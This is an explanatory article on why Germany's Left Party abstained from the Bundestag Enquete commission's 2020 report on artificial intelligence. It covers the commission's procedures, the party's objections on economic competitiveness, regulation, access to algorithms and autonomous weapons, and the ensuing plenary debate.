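# The Left Party's dissent from the German Bundestag's 2020 report on artificial intelligence

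## What was the commission, and how could its members dissent?

On 28 October 2020 a commission of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, published a report of about 800 pages on artificial intelligence. Members from all six parliamentary groups (Fraktionen), each made up of one party or of allied parties, had worked on it for two years. Five groups approved the report. The Left (Die Linke), a socialist party then in opposition, abstained. It had also filed special votes (Sondervoten), which are dissenting or additional statements by some of a commission's members, printed in the report. Petra Sitte, who led The Left's work on the commission, said the party abstained because the report focused on Germany's place in economic competition.

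### An inquiry body of politicians and experts

The report came from an Enquete commission, in which members of parliament and outside experts study a broad subject together and recommend action. Enquete commissions differ from committees of inquiry, which investigate scandals and have their own article in the constitution. *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages* (Heyer and Liening, 2004), a Bundestag brochure, traces the idea to the 1960s, when ministries were acquiring more staff and scientific advisers. Critics feared that parliament would come to depend on opinion polls and interest groups' expertise. The Bundestag added the new commissions to its rules of procedure in June 1969.

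An Enquete commission cannot legislate. Under a March 2000 ruling, parliament also may not refer a bill to one for joint deliberation. The ruling appears in the Bundestag's *GO-BT*, which collects the rules of procedure and official interpretations of them. The commission can give an opinion on the bill as expert advice. Approving an Enquete report therefore does not legally bind a party, but it does put the party's name to a shared text that others can later quote against it.

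Each parliamentary group sends its own members of parliament, generally in proportion to its strength, and names experts, whom the president of the Bundestag then appoints. The experts have the same rights as the politicians, including the right to vote and to file special votes, except that they may not chair meetings. According to Heyer and Liening, groups look for experts whose general outlook supports their own position, but these experts usually feel much less bound by the party line than the politicians do. Members with the same political leaning often argue hard with each other.

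The two governing groups, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), agreed in May 2018 to propose the commission on AI. In their decision (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018), they called AI a decisive factor in competition between companies and said that Germany should now take the lead in innovation. They also wanted the commission to examine the technology's challenges.

The Bundestag set up the commission on 28 June 2018 through a joint decision of four groups, the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the liberal FDP and the Left, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018). The Left therefore helped to found the body whose report it later declined to approve, and did so when the economic ambition was already clear. The plan also had social and political aims. In the same press release, Sören Bartol, a deputy leader of the SPD's group,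 tied global leadership in innovation to European values and called for democratic control of decisions based on algorithms. The commission's full title, "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential", also covered more than economics.

The commission held its constituent meeting on 27 September 2018, as René Röspel, spokesman for the SPD's members on the commission, announced in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). It had 38 members, 19 from parliament and 19 experts, which was more than the usual 22 to 26 in the years before 2004. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired it.

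### Six project groups, and one seat in thirteen

Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members who later compiled a reading edition of the report for trade unionists, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. Each of the six project groups examined one area of life and wrote its own part of the report, with its own recommendations. A general part, the Mantelbericht, covers topics that concern all the groups, such as data, discrimination, risk, law and ethics.

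The members also narrowed their focus to systems that learn from data how to do a particular task, and to uses that already existed or looked realistic within a few years. They thought machines with anything like the full range of human abilities were very unlikely in the short or medium term.

Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one project group. The table lists the chairs and the Left's seats as of 12 June 2020, based on the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020).

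| Project group | Chair | The Left's member | The Left's deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Economy | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| 2. State | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Katharina Zweig |
| 3. Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Petra Sitte | Achim Kessler |
| 4. Work, education, research | René Röspel (SPD) | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| 5. Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Andreas Wagner |
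| 6. Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Petra Sitte | Katharina Zweig |

Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and Tatti were members of parliament, and each took two of the six subjects. Sitte was also a deputy leader of the Left's parliamentary group. Domscheit-Berg chaired the group on the state, whose subjects included public administration, smart cities, and internal and external security. Tatti had the economy and work, and Sitte later told parliament that the potential for conflict was especially great in these two. Kessler and Wagner, also members of parliament for the Left, were deputies. Butollo, a sociologist, and Zweig, a computer scientist, were two of the commission's 19 experts, and both are listed in the party's row.

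The same list shows that the Left could decide little by voting. Not counting deputies, every project group had thirteen seats. CDU/CSU held five, the SPD three and the far-right AfD (Alternative for Germany) two, while the FDP, the Greens and the Left had one each. The governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD could therefore carry any point with its eight votes if it stayed together. A member of the Left could persuade others, and the final text may well owe something to that, but could not block a sentence. A member who had lost an argument could only have the disagreement printed.

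### Special votes and replies

The right of Enquete commission members to file special votes comes from rulings on how to interpret the Bundestag's rules of procedure. Paragraph 56 of the rules, which governs these commissions, does not mention special votes. A February 1998 ruling in the Bundestag collection allows every member, even one with only an advisory role, to write special votes on an interim or final report and have them included in it. A December 2000 ruling requires the commission to include in its interim reports special votes that express the view of a minority or a single member. The majority cannot veto a special vote, and its author must only follow the law and the rules on proper language that apply to all parliamentary papers.

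Members could also record dissent in a footnote before the final report. In December 2019 the project group on the economy published a summary of its provisional results, *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019). According to a footnote, a minority of the group held that public support should go only to AI that serves the common good (Gemeinwohl), not to AI as such. The footnote gives no names. The minority may well have included the Left, since Tatti sat on the group and Sitte later expressed a similar view in parliament, but others may have shared it.

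The finished report contains 71 special votes and six replies, by Schröder and Röspel's count. A reply (Replik) lets members answer a special vote in print. Neither paragraph 56 nor the rulings of 1998 and 2000 provide for replies, which suggests that the commission decided for itself to allow them.

Seventy-one is a large number for a report that nearly everyone approved, and the Left cannot take credit for all of it. The minutes of the plenary debate of 5 November 2020, the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020), show that every parliamentary group had filed at least one:

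- Nadine Schön said that CDU/CSU had used its special vote to argue for a more permissive policy on data.
- Mario Brandenburg said that the FDP had used the device sparingly, and gave as an example its opposition to ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a system must meet before anyone uses it.
- Anna Christmann said that the Greens had called in theirs for clear rules on how AI selects the information, or disinformation, that people see.
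- Peter Felser said that the AfD had attached several additional votes.
- Elvan Korkmaz-Emre described an SPD vote in favour of rules graded by risk.

The most important entries on this list are the SPD and CDU/CSU. They governed together and had a majority in every project group, yet each still wanted to add something missing from the common text.

It is less clear how many of the 71 came from the Left. Hansjörg Durz of CDU/CSU told the Bundestag that the party had used special votes "at many points" and that this was perfectly in order. His colleague Stefan Sauer objected to their length. He put the special votes at more than 90 pages, against some 500 pages drafted by the commission itself, and held the Left and the AfD chiefly responsible. Neither man gave a figure for each group, and Sauer was making a complaint, so his division of the blame is at best a rough guide.

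Any member may file a special vote alone, so a vote from the Left's side could carry the names of the politicians, an expert, or both. Experts did sometimes take part. Korkmaz-Emre, for example, thanked Jan Kuhlen, one of the SPD's experts, for his help with the SPD's vote. But neither that case nor being listed in the party's row shows that Butollo or Zweig signed the Left's vote or helped with it.

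The sources for the Left's position are therefore Sitte's speech in the debate of 5 November and her press statement on the report. They are good evidence of what the party thought, but they don't show how its special votes were worded, which chapters they addressed, or who signed them.

### The vote on the report

A member could file a special vote and still approve the report as a whole, and most of those who dissented did both. In the clearest case, the AfD's Felser called the report the lowest common denominator of all the groups but said that his group had voted for it. Only The Left abstained. Hoffmann (2020) reports the same result in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly *Jungle World*. In the plenary debate, several CDU/CSU speakers reproached The Left for abstaining.

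In that debate, Sauer attributed the abstention only to the Left, and Kluckert of the FDP, who criticized the AfD's contribution, also confirmed that the AfD supported the text. Sauer had said earlier that the commission had failed to bring everyone along and had "lost" both the AfD and the Left, which on its own could suggest that both groups withheld their approval. His complaint about the AfD is best read as a reference to its special votes.

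The abstention took place in the commission, not in the plenary debate, where the Bundestag took note of the report without voting on it. Schäuble, the president of the Bundestag, closed the item by stating that the groups had cast their differing votes inside the commission and that there were no motions before the plenary. He did not say when the commission had voted. It presented its results to the public on 28 September 2020, at an event whose programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), listed Sitte to sum up for the Left. A photograph in the picture archive of the Bundestag (2020) shows Kolbe handing the final report to Schäuble a month later, on 28 October. The commission had almost certainly voted by then, since the groups would hardly have handed over a final report that they had not yet adopted.

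Schäuble and everyone else in the debate spoke of the votes of the parliamentary groups. In the commission, the experts voted too, each with their own vote. No speaker mentioned whether Butollo and Zweig abstained along with the Left's politicians.

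## Why did the Left object to the majority's economic aims?

Petra Sitte criticized the commission majority's "focus on pure *Standortlogik*," her word for judging AI policy by whether it makes Germany or Europe a more competitive place to do business. In the press statement that Hoffmann quotes, she gave this as the reason for the abstention. She said the report defined Europe's development only by competition with the United States and China, and had no proposals for building AI on a different European idea of social and democratic values.

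### Sitte's argument

Sitte gave her reasons at greater length in the Bundestag's plenary debate on the report. She said nobody on the commission disputed that AI will change society. Because the people who program and use AI have interests of their own, she wanted society and politics to keep control of AI systems, and the commission to balance the common good against economic interests. She said the Left had to push for this again and again, but the majority finally chose *Standortlogik* (the logic of competing as a business location) because AI is a market worth billions. She expected AI to deepen social conflicts that had existed long before it.

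She also complained that the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half, until there were results. Anna Christmann of the Greens agreed that the online consultation had come much too late, and Mario Brandenburg of the FDP said more participation would have been good.

She also argued that Germany might produce the odd successful AI application, but no single product could compete with the concentrated power of the data economy. The majority largely agreed. In passages of the final report that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the commission explains that companies with large collections of data have an advantage in using AI, and that rivals without access to those data find it hard or impossible to challenge them. These rivals could pool their own data, but such plans often fail because pooling might break competition law.

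The practical argument and the charge of *Standortlogik* are independent. If a German company caught up with Google, the practical argument would fail, but Sitte could still object that competitiveness was the wrong measure of success.

She described the two leading powers, China and the United States, as warnings. She said that the Chinese state uses AI for total political surveillance, and that American companies use it to exploit every part of life for profit and to monitor their employees. She wanted Europe to cooperate and to regulate the platform market, which she called opaque and controlled by a few companies. She demanded quick and bold decisions but named no particular law.

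Finally, Sitte wanted AI to contribute to a social and ecological transformation of the economy. She argued that if its developers ignored the social setting, an unchecked "ideology of growth" would make power and wealth still more unequal. This forecast is the least secure part of her case, because the commission's project group on the economy had found studies to support both hopeful and gloomy views of AI, but no generally accepted data from which to make reliable forecasts.

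The Greens also disliked the idea of a race. In a motion to parliament, they rejected a "blind race" with the United States or China and called for a separate European path that kept social justice and basic rights in view, though they also warned that Germany was in danger of falling behind (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2018). Two years later the Greens approved the report, and Christmann praised its "European spirit", while Sitte found no European alternative in its 800 pages.

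### Which AI should public money support?

The disagreement had consequences for public spending. In the economy group's interim summary of December 2019, published as the Bundestag's *PG 1 Projektgruppenbericht*, the majority asked the state to spend more on AI and to target the money better, with a focus on start-ups, applied research, scientific expertise, small and medium-sized companies, and infrastructure. The group noted that the three billion euros Germany planned to spend by 2025 was more than France or Britain had planned, but that a single Chinese city intended to spend 12.8 billion. Such comparisons are a fair example of what Sitte meant by *Standortlogik*.

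The unnamed minority in the footnote wanted to fund only AI that serves the common good. Another footnote in the summary names the SPD and the Greens as dissenters who did not regard personal data protection as an obstacle.

Suppose three companies apply for a grant. One is writing software that works out how much each customer of an online shop is willing to pay. Another wants to cut the energy a town uses to heat its public housing, and a third wants to predict when machine tools will break down. Under the majority's approach, all three could qualify if their technology was promising and they had a good chance of growing. Under the minority's rule, the heating project would qualify but the pricing software would not.

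The minority's rule is hard to apply to the machine-tool company. If safe jobs and higher tax revenue count as serving the common good, the rule would allow nearly everything that the majority would fund, and if they don't, it would exclude much of the AI that factories use. Someone would also have to judge a project's social value in advance, which is difficult for basic research with no single use. One argument for the rule is that private investors already have a reason to fund profitable software, so public money probably makes more difference where they don't.

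The commission accepted much of that last point. According to the extracts in Schröder and Röspel, the final report calls for targeted public funding where AI could benefit society but struggles to establish itself in the market. The economy group also wanted to favour uses that limit new monopolies and further social and ecological goals. The project group on the state proposed a Social Innovation Fund to pay for AI that serves the common good.

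The economy group recommended strategic support for uses of AI that promise social benefit *or* lasting potential for creating economic value. The pricing software could still get its grant under the second criterion. The minority's rule would have removed that criterion and limited support to uses that promise social benefit.

### The dispute over work

Sitte said the conflict in the project groups on work and the economy arose over how AI might affect inequality. The work group's summary of its results, the Bundestag's *PG 4 Projektgruppenbericht*, published in September 2020, gives the majority's position but also includes several disagreements set out by the members.

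The Left's members had little evidence to work from, since only six per cent of German companies were using AI in 2020 and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to. In earlier waves of automation, new jobs had more than replaced those lost. The members doubted that they could rely on this pattern to continue, because AI might affect mental work, which earlier automation had mostly not affected. Some people could also lose their jobs while employers elsewhere could not find the skilled staff they needed.

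The speakers in the plenary debate drew different conclusions from this uncertainty. Marc Biadacz of CDU/CSU called AI a huge opportunity and expected very many new jobs, including some for people without degrees. Marc Jongen of the AfD thought that nobody could prevent the loss of millions of jobs and wanted as many new ones to appear in Germany. René Röspel of the SPD objected to offsetting lost jobs against new ones. If robots replace ten forklift drivers and twenty jobs appear somewhere else, he said, his party cares about what happens to the ten. He had made the same argument in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), in which the party promised to defend "good work" in the age of AI.

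Another difficulty was control at the workplace, where the work group saw little difference between software that helps employees and software that takes decisions away from them, speeds up their work, watches them more closely and makes their experience worth less. The group recommended stronger co-determination, the German system in which elected employee representatives share in some company decisions. It wanted these representatives to have a say from the moment a company decides what an AI system is for, to influence workloads and training, and to have easy access to outside experts at the employer's or the public's expense.

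These demands suggest that the commission cared about more than business. Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist whom the SPD had named as an expert, checked the final report against 21 demands of his union, ver.di. He judged that the commission had met 15, partly met four and failed to meet two, though his scoring is generous in places. The four partly met demands were a fair distribution of work, stronger social insurance with contributions from platform companies, a legal right to lifelong training, and a data protection law for employees. The two unmet demands were state-supported part-time work for people in training and protection for whistleblowers.

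Several of these gaps concern who pays and who has an enforceable right, which is close to Sitte's complaint. She ended her speech by promising to work for stronger social security systems. The work group had barely discussed the future of these systems, saying it had run out of time and suggesting that another body take up the subject.

### The case for competing

The CDU/CSU saw more danger in missing the opportunities of AI than in pursuing them too eagerly. Nadine Schön wanted to replace the principle of collecting as little data as possible with one of handling data carefully. Companies and researchers could then draw on shared data pools looked after by trustees. Giving more firms access to data is also an answer to market concentration, if a few corporations are powerful because they have the data. Hansjörg Durz made that case directly, saying that the coalition was already reforming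 competition law so that many small companies, and not just a few large ones, could benefit from AI. Stefan Sauer thought that Germans spent too much time talking about what they disliked in America and China, and should build their own AI within Europe.

The FDP had pressed for better financing of start-ups and more room to experiment. Brandenburg also criticized colleagues who, in his view, wanted to hand social problems over to a technology. AI is a tool, he said, and cannot suddenly solve problems that humanity has built up over thousands of years. Sitte did not think AI would solve them either, but she and Brandenburg disagreed about whether the tool is neutral. He thought that society's problems need other remedies and that the technology should be free to develop, while she thought that a tool developed in an unequal economy will make the inequality worse.

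Members of the economy group had argued over the same point, with some regarding AI systems as an "empty shell" without values of their own. The final report's chapter on ethics is closer to Sitte's view, since the commission wrote there that developers always build their values into technology.

The AfD's main concern was Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Peter Felser listed American laptops, search engines and shops, and Chinese networks, and warned that Europe was becoming a "digital colony". He wanted European hardware, software and networks, and protection for medium-sized German companies against the big technology corporations. He and Sitte worried about some of the same companies, but his remedy was competitive European technology, while Sitte wanted to change the rules of the market.

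Danyal Bayaz of the Greens made the most serious challenge to Sitte. He argued that only those who build technology can set standards for it, so a country that wants to lead in the ethics of AI must also lead in using it. He also rejected any suggestion that Europe stood equally far from China and the United States, since Europeans and Americans share democracy and human rights. This is a good objection to Sitte's two warnings, but Bayaz's claim about standards is less certain. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD pointed out in the same debate that the EU's data protection law had won recognition around the world. Europe had achieved that without leading the data economy. Sitte's plan to regulate the platforms relies on the same kind of influence.

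### Did the majority ignore the common good?

Sitte's claim that the report defined European AI *only* by competition is overstated. In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the economy group warns that promoting AI for economic motives alone would push aside principles on which society rests. It wanted basic rights, democracy and the common good to guide funding and regulation. Its picture of a successful 2030 includes a more equal distribution of income and wealth, though the members did not explain there how this would happen. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), Röspel had already promised that social progress would follow technological progress.

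Schröder and Röspel chose their extracts for trade unionists, so the extracts show that the report contains such passages, but not how much weight those passages carry in it. Some of the extracts also support Sitte. The commission listed the common good among its ethical principles and explained it in brackets as "promotion of prosperity, benefits, interests". It recommended ethical principles partly to win public acceptance of AI, which it wanted because it expected AI to bring prosperity. Coalition speakers reasoned similarly in parliament. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD said that trustworthy AI could be a "unique selling point", and Schön hoped that AI "made in Europe" would set the continent apart.

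The majority treated prosperity as part of the common good and competitiveness as a way to reach it, while Sitte held that the common good has to be weighed against economic interests and sometimes has to take priority over them. Both sides could sincerely say that they put people first. The difference mattered only when economic interests conflicted with the common good, as they do with the pricing software.

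Florian Butollo, one of the Left's two experts on the commission, returned to the question five years later in *Big Tech kontra Gemeinwohl* (Butollo and Görnemann, 2025), a policy paper for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. He and Görnemann argue that concentrated power is a structural feature of the AI economy. The large platform companies have their users' data and collect knowledge from elsewhere, often disregarding copyright. They also run the data centres and can put AI into software that people already use. German companies worry about depending on them, but still mostly choose Microsoft, Google and Amazon as partners when they introduce AI. That fits Sitte's prediction about single German products, though it doesn't show that her alternative would have worked better.

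In their paper, Butollo and Görnemann also make a version of the old footnote's argument, that public funding for AI should follow clear goals that serve the common good. They add details that Sitte's speech lacked, proposing open-source AI (which anyone may use and adapt), publicly run language models, new taxes, action against monopolies, and international partnerships. They also concede something to Bayaz, because they want Europe to build its own advanced AI and cloud infrastructure. They expect open-source projects to make Europe more competitive, among other benefits.

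## What rules for AI did the Left want that the report did not demand?

Besides attacking *Standortlogik*, Sitte told parliament that the report was too weak on regulation. She wanted binding standards that become stricter as risks grow, access to the algorithms that influence decisions, and an immediate ban on autonomous weapons. She was concerned about discrimination, surveillance, growing inequality, and machines that kill without a human decision.

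The English summary of the report (Bundestag, 2020) records one of the Left's special votes in a footnote. In that vote, Sitte, Tatti and Butollo dissented from the summary's chapter on business and work. The chapter on regulation and government, which covers risk and weapons, has no footnote recording a dissent by the Left, though the party may have dissented from the longer chapters it summarizes.

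### Binding rules that tighten with risk

A system of risk classes sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and sets stricter rules for each higher class. In 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel advising the German government, proposed five classes, ranging from uses that need no special rules to uses that the law should forbid.

At an office that pays housing benefit, a chatbot that gives the opening hours can do little harm, so it might only have to identify itself as a machine. A program that checks forms for missing documents could delay a payment, so the office might have to tell applicants about it and keep a record of its mistakes. A program that estimates which applicants are committing fraud could leave a family without money for the rent. An ex ante rule might require the office to show an inspector, before using the program, what data it was trained on and how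 often it wrongly flags people.

Sitte said risk-class models already existed for health care, finance, and state and social institutions, and that politicians now had to start making decisions. She thought the commission should have worked on this more thoroughly. According to the summary, the commission's members disagreed about sorting AI systems into general classes in advance.

The Left and the report were much closer on the state's own systems. In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the project group on the state wanted public authorities to classify the risk of every system based on machine learning and set transparency requirements accordingly. The commission also recommended regular checks for discrimination wherever equal treatment is especially important, such as in access to social benefits. These checks would cover both the machine's result and the official's final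 decision.

So the report recommended much of what Sitte wanted for the housing office. The Left's Domscheit-Berg had chaired the group that wrote this part, and the coalition evidently let it through, though it had the votes to stop it. But the recommendations were not binding. In a 2023 Bundestag motion, the Left complained that the government was using AI widely without having applied the commission's advice for the public sector.

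The Left and the report differed more on rules for private companies. The commission warned against placing AI under general suspicion and wanted to limit special requirements to high-risk uses. It suggested certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments as parts of a common EU strategy. Existing authorities would enforce the AI rules in their own sectors, alongside the rules they already enforced. This could work well in health care, where medical devices already have to meet special rules. It is less promising for software that sorts job applications, because recruitment has no regulator comparable to the banking supervisor.

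The commission wanted laws to replace platforms' voluntary promises on political microtargeting, which uses data about people's behaviour to choose the election advertising they see. Sitte wanted binding standards for AI in general.

Nadine Schön of CDU/CSU preferred to regulate each context of use and opposed fine distinctions between risk classes. She said that not every AI is the same and that a great deal depends on where people use it. Supporters of risk classes could agree, since image recognition that sorts holiday photos would fall into a lower class than the same technique looking for tumours. In practice, general classes let lawmakers declare all recruitment software high-risk in advance, so every company that sells it knows what to expect. If authorities judge each context separately, the rules can fit better, but a use that no authority has examined may have no special rules at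 all.

The EU later combined the two ideas in its AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German network of AI experts, the high-risk class includes products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. It also generally includes stand-alone systems in certain listed categories.

Mario Brandenburg of the FDP rejected ex ante regulation altogether, calling it regulation in "anticipatory obedience". He said Germans had too little experience with AI to judge it for themselves and would learn to do so only by using it. He also thought it absurd for a country that was behind to ask for strict rules, like someone last in a race demanding a speed limit for the others.

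His first argument suits a translation app, which people can try and then delete, but not the housing office's fraud program, which applicants do not choose and may never learn about. The racing comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because a German rule on using AI would apply to American products in Germany too. Strict rules could still hurt small German firms more than large foreign ones, which can more easily afford lawyers and tests.

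Without rules that apply before harm occurs, people who are harmed have to rely on the courts. The commission considered existing liability law basically adequate and saw no urgent need for new provisions on AI. But a person who sues has to show what went wrong, which is why the commission itself wanted technical standards to make AI processes traceable.

René Röspel of the SPD was closer to Sitte. He said many people ask whether an algorithm will one day make decisions about them, and that his party's answer was no. He called for graduated risk management based on the precautionary principle, which means acting on a serious risk before anyone has proved the harm. The SPD's special vote on graded rules took the same position.

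The SPD had also proposed an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms, named after the associations that test the safety of German cars. According to Hoffmann, the party wanted to prevent software from discriminating against people, for example when banks use it to judge their credit or employers use it to assess their job applications. The body could also have made algorithms more transparent and checked that AI-controlled processes were safe. The commission could not agree on it. Hoffmann does not say who objected, but the SPD, the Greens and the Left together were a minority in every project group.

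Schröder, the trade unionist on the commission, was more satisfied. His union had demanded a binding check for dangers before any use of AI, and he marked this demand as fully met. His own extracts support that for the state's learning systems, but for companies they include only requirements for high-risk uses.

### Access to algorithms

Sitte began her case for access with how people make AI. Programmers write the instructions, the system trains on data, and everyone expects more data to make the results more accurate. But people make mistakes. If the algorithm is faulty or the data are one-sided, she said, the machine does not "err", but its results look highly questionable and people will not accept them.

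More data may not correct a program's bias. Suppose a housing office used to investigate applicants with foreign names more often than others. It would have found more fraud among them simply because it checked them more often. A program trained on the old files could learn to treat a foreign name as a sign of fraud, and adding more files from the same office would only strengthen that association.

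An applicant cannot tell from one rejection letter whether the program is biased. Detecting bias requires comparing many decisions or testing the program with pairs of applications that differ only in the name. The public control of AI that Sitte wanted depends on such tests. She said that if AI was going to permanently influence people's decisions, people had to keep access to the algorithms to preserve their sovereignty.

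She did not say who should have access, or to what. Publishing the program's code would often reveal little. The commission explained that people set up only the basis of a learning system, which then adjusts itself by training on data and often behaves in ways that are hard to follow. An inspector would need to know the training data and be allowed to run tests.

Companies could object that this exposes their trade secrets, and the housing office that fraudsters would study its criteria. Confidential inspections, which the SPD's inspection body might have carried out, would address both objections. But Parliament and the public would then have to trust the inspectors' reports, which would give them less control than Sitte seems to have wanted.

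The report recommended giving people information more than access. For high-risk systems used by the state, the project group recommended disclosing what data a system was based on, the kind and quality of information that went into it, and which quality standards applied. It wanted citizens' groups, welfare organizations and disability associations to take part early in the debate over criteria and the choice of data. The commission also said that anyone affected by an AI-based decision must receive enough information to exercise their rights and, if necessary, challenge the decision.

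The commission asked less of private providers, recommending that they explain how their systems reach decisions to a degree appropriate to the interests involved. It also wanted a balance between consumers and businesses that would not obstruct innovation. A bank could probably meet that standard by explaining in general terms why it had refused a loan, without letting anyone test its software for bias.

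The constitution already limits AI more strictly in public administration. People in Germany can challenge the state's actions in court, and where an official has discretion, judges need to know the reasons for the decision. The commission concluded that authorities cannot use learning systems for discretionary decisions as long as it remains hidden how the systems reach their results. Fully automatic decisions are legal only where a law expressly allows them and prescribes a fixed result once certain conditions are met.

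When a program only advises, for example by warning of fraud, an official may still make the final decision. But if officials almost always follow the warnings, the program in effect decides, and the law did not cover this case. The commission did not know how often officials go against such advice, and said research into this was needed to determine whether a new law was necessary. In the meantime, access to the program would let outsiders look for bias.

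Access to algorithms matters for surveillance too, since people cannot easily object to monitoring they don't understand. The commission wanted the state to weigh the benefits of using AI for public safety carefully against basic rights. Marc Jongen of the AfD shared some of Sitte's fear of Chinese-style surveillance and warned of a "dictatorship 2.0", but in his speech he did not ask for access to algorithms.

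### *Ächtung* or an immediate ban?

Lethal autonomous weapons would choose and attack people without human control. Around 2020 no weapon could do this reliably in a complex, changing battle, but technically advanced countries were giving their weapons more autonomy, partly because machines react faster than soldiers. The commission recommended *Ächtung*, a German word for outlawing or condemning something. Sitte called this "much too vague" and said parliament should call on the government to demand an immediate ban as the starting point for negotiations. Some of the Greens applauded.

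A ban in international law is normally a treaty in which states promise not to develop, own or use a weapon, and it binds only the states that join. The German word *Ächtung* can mean such a treaty, but it can also mean a non-binding political declaration that a weapon is unacceptable.

Sitte was right that the word *Ächtung* covered up a disagreement. In the extracts, the project group on the state reports a consensus that autonomous weapons should be subject to international *Ächtung*, but no agreement on whether negotiations should aim for a ban. Members could therefore approve the same sentence whether or not they wanted a ban. Readers of the official English summary would not see this disagreement, because the summary translates the recommendation as a call for a "worldwide ban". Schröder also marked his union's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons as fully met.

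The customary wording has a sensible diplomatic purpose. The commission wanted the government to take an approach that would involve as many states as possible, and states developing such weapons may walk away from talks if the outcome seems fixed. A treaty without them would not restrain the armies that matter most. There was also no internationally accepted definition of an autonomous weapon, which the project group said had made its work harder. A broad definition could forbid defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, while a narrow one could permit almost everything.

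The Left could reply that settling a definition is part of the negotiators' job, and that a government that opens with a vague demand is unlikely to end up with a strict treaty. The word "immediate" is harder to defend, because an international ban depends on other governments. Germany could renounce such weapons immediately on its own, but Sitte did not say whether she also wanted a German ban in the meantime.

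The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. IMI (2019), a German research group critical of militarization, reports that experts had discussed them there since 2014 and that a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and IMI saw no prospect of one. If Germany had demanded a ban, the members would therefore have had to argue first about the group's mandate.

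IMI still found the forum useful because governments learn there about the problems of particular weapons. Those that come to favour regulation or *Ächtung* can then act together, if necessary outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s. They thought the CCW's rules on mines were too weak, so they agreed on a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty supports Sitte's position by showing that a clear demand can lead to a real ban, but it also supports the commission's worry about leaving out powerful states.

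In April 2026 the experts were still negotiating over the definition of autonomous weapons and the need for strict bans, according to the AfD's preface to a set of parliamentary questions, printed in the German government's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026).

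## How did parliament and the press respond, and what became of the demands?

Other members responded to few of these demands when the Bundestag debated the report on the morning of 5 November 2020. Parliament had set aside an hour, and fifteen members spoke. Sitte spoke fifth and was the only speaker from the Left. Of the ten who followed her, four addressed her party directly: Stefan Sauer, Hansjörg Durz and Marc Biadacz of CDU/CSU, and Daniela Kluckert of the FDP. They talked mostly about the abstention. None of them mentioned her charge of *Standortlogik* or her call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

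### The missing public

Sitte's complaint that the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half found the widest support outside her party. She argued that because AI raises both hopes and fears, interested members of the public should join the discussion as early as possible and have a share in the conclusions. Such a delay must never happen in an Enquete commission again, she said. According to the Bundestag minutes, some of the Greens and Mario Brandenburg of the FDP applauded.

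The project group on the economy published its provisional results fifteen months after the commission first met, which fits her account. Anna Christmann agreed with her about the late online consultation, and had no reason to help the Left, since her own party, the Greens, had approved the report.

Brandenburg blamed the decision that set up the commission, because it had treated the report as guidance for parliament. He said that two years of talk about high technology had produced 800 pages of paper, which he could not even read if he were an AI. He wanted more participation, a more modern format and a wider audience.

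Nobody from CDU/CSU or the SPD replied to the charge. Sitte wanted the public to help shape the conclusions, while Sauer, the commission's deputy chair, described people who knew too little about AI and needed more information before they would accept it.

### The quarrel over the abstention

Just before Sitte spoke, Brandenburg called compromise a value in itself, and members of every group except the AfD applauded, including some from the Left. Without naming a party, he then said it made no sense to seek a compromise for two years and then write a treatise on how one would have done everything better.

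Sitte set out her objections to the report without mentioning that her party had abstained, so her opponents brought it up. Sauer first grouped her with Marc Jongen of the AfD as voices of mistrust, which he thought was the wrong basis for dealing with the future. He said that the commission had "lost" both groups, then added that they had really left of their own accord. Jessica Tatti called out "Nonsense! Outrageous!" and later shouted that the Left did not have to agree with him on everything.

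Kluckert argued more convincingly that the abstention was regrettable because the other groups had accepted so many of the Left's demands. She gave no examples, but the chapter on the state partly supports her, since it includes risk classes and transparency rules for public authorities. She then accused the Left of using democratic customs that it was not prepared to support. Next, she complained that the AfD had approved the report without writing a line or joining a discussion in the project group she chaired. This weakened her accusation, because it showed that a party's vote was a poor measure of whether it had cooperated.

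Durz was friendlier. He said the Left had taken an active part in the search for compromise and the discussions with it had been good, which made its abstention all the harder to understand. But he also asked where it would lead if parties no longer stood up for compromise, and he connected this with the American presidential election two days earlier. He had opened his speech with the warning that Twitter attached to a message in which Donald Trump accused his opponent of stealing the election. Jan Korte of the Left called out that people were surely allowed their own opinion.

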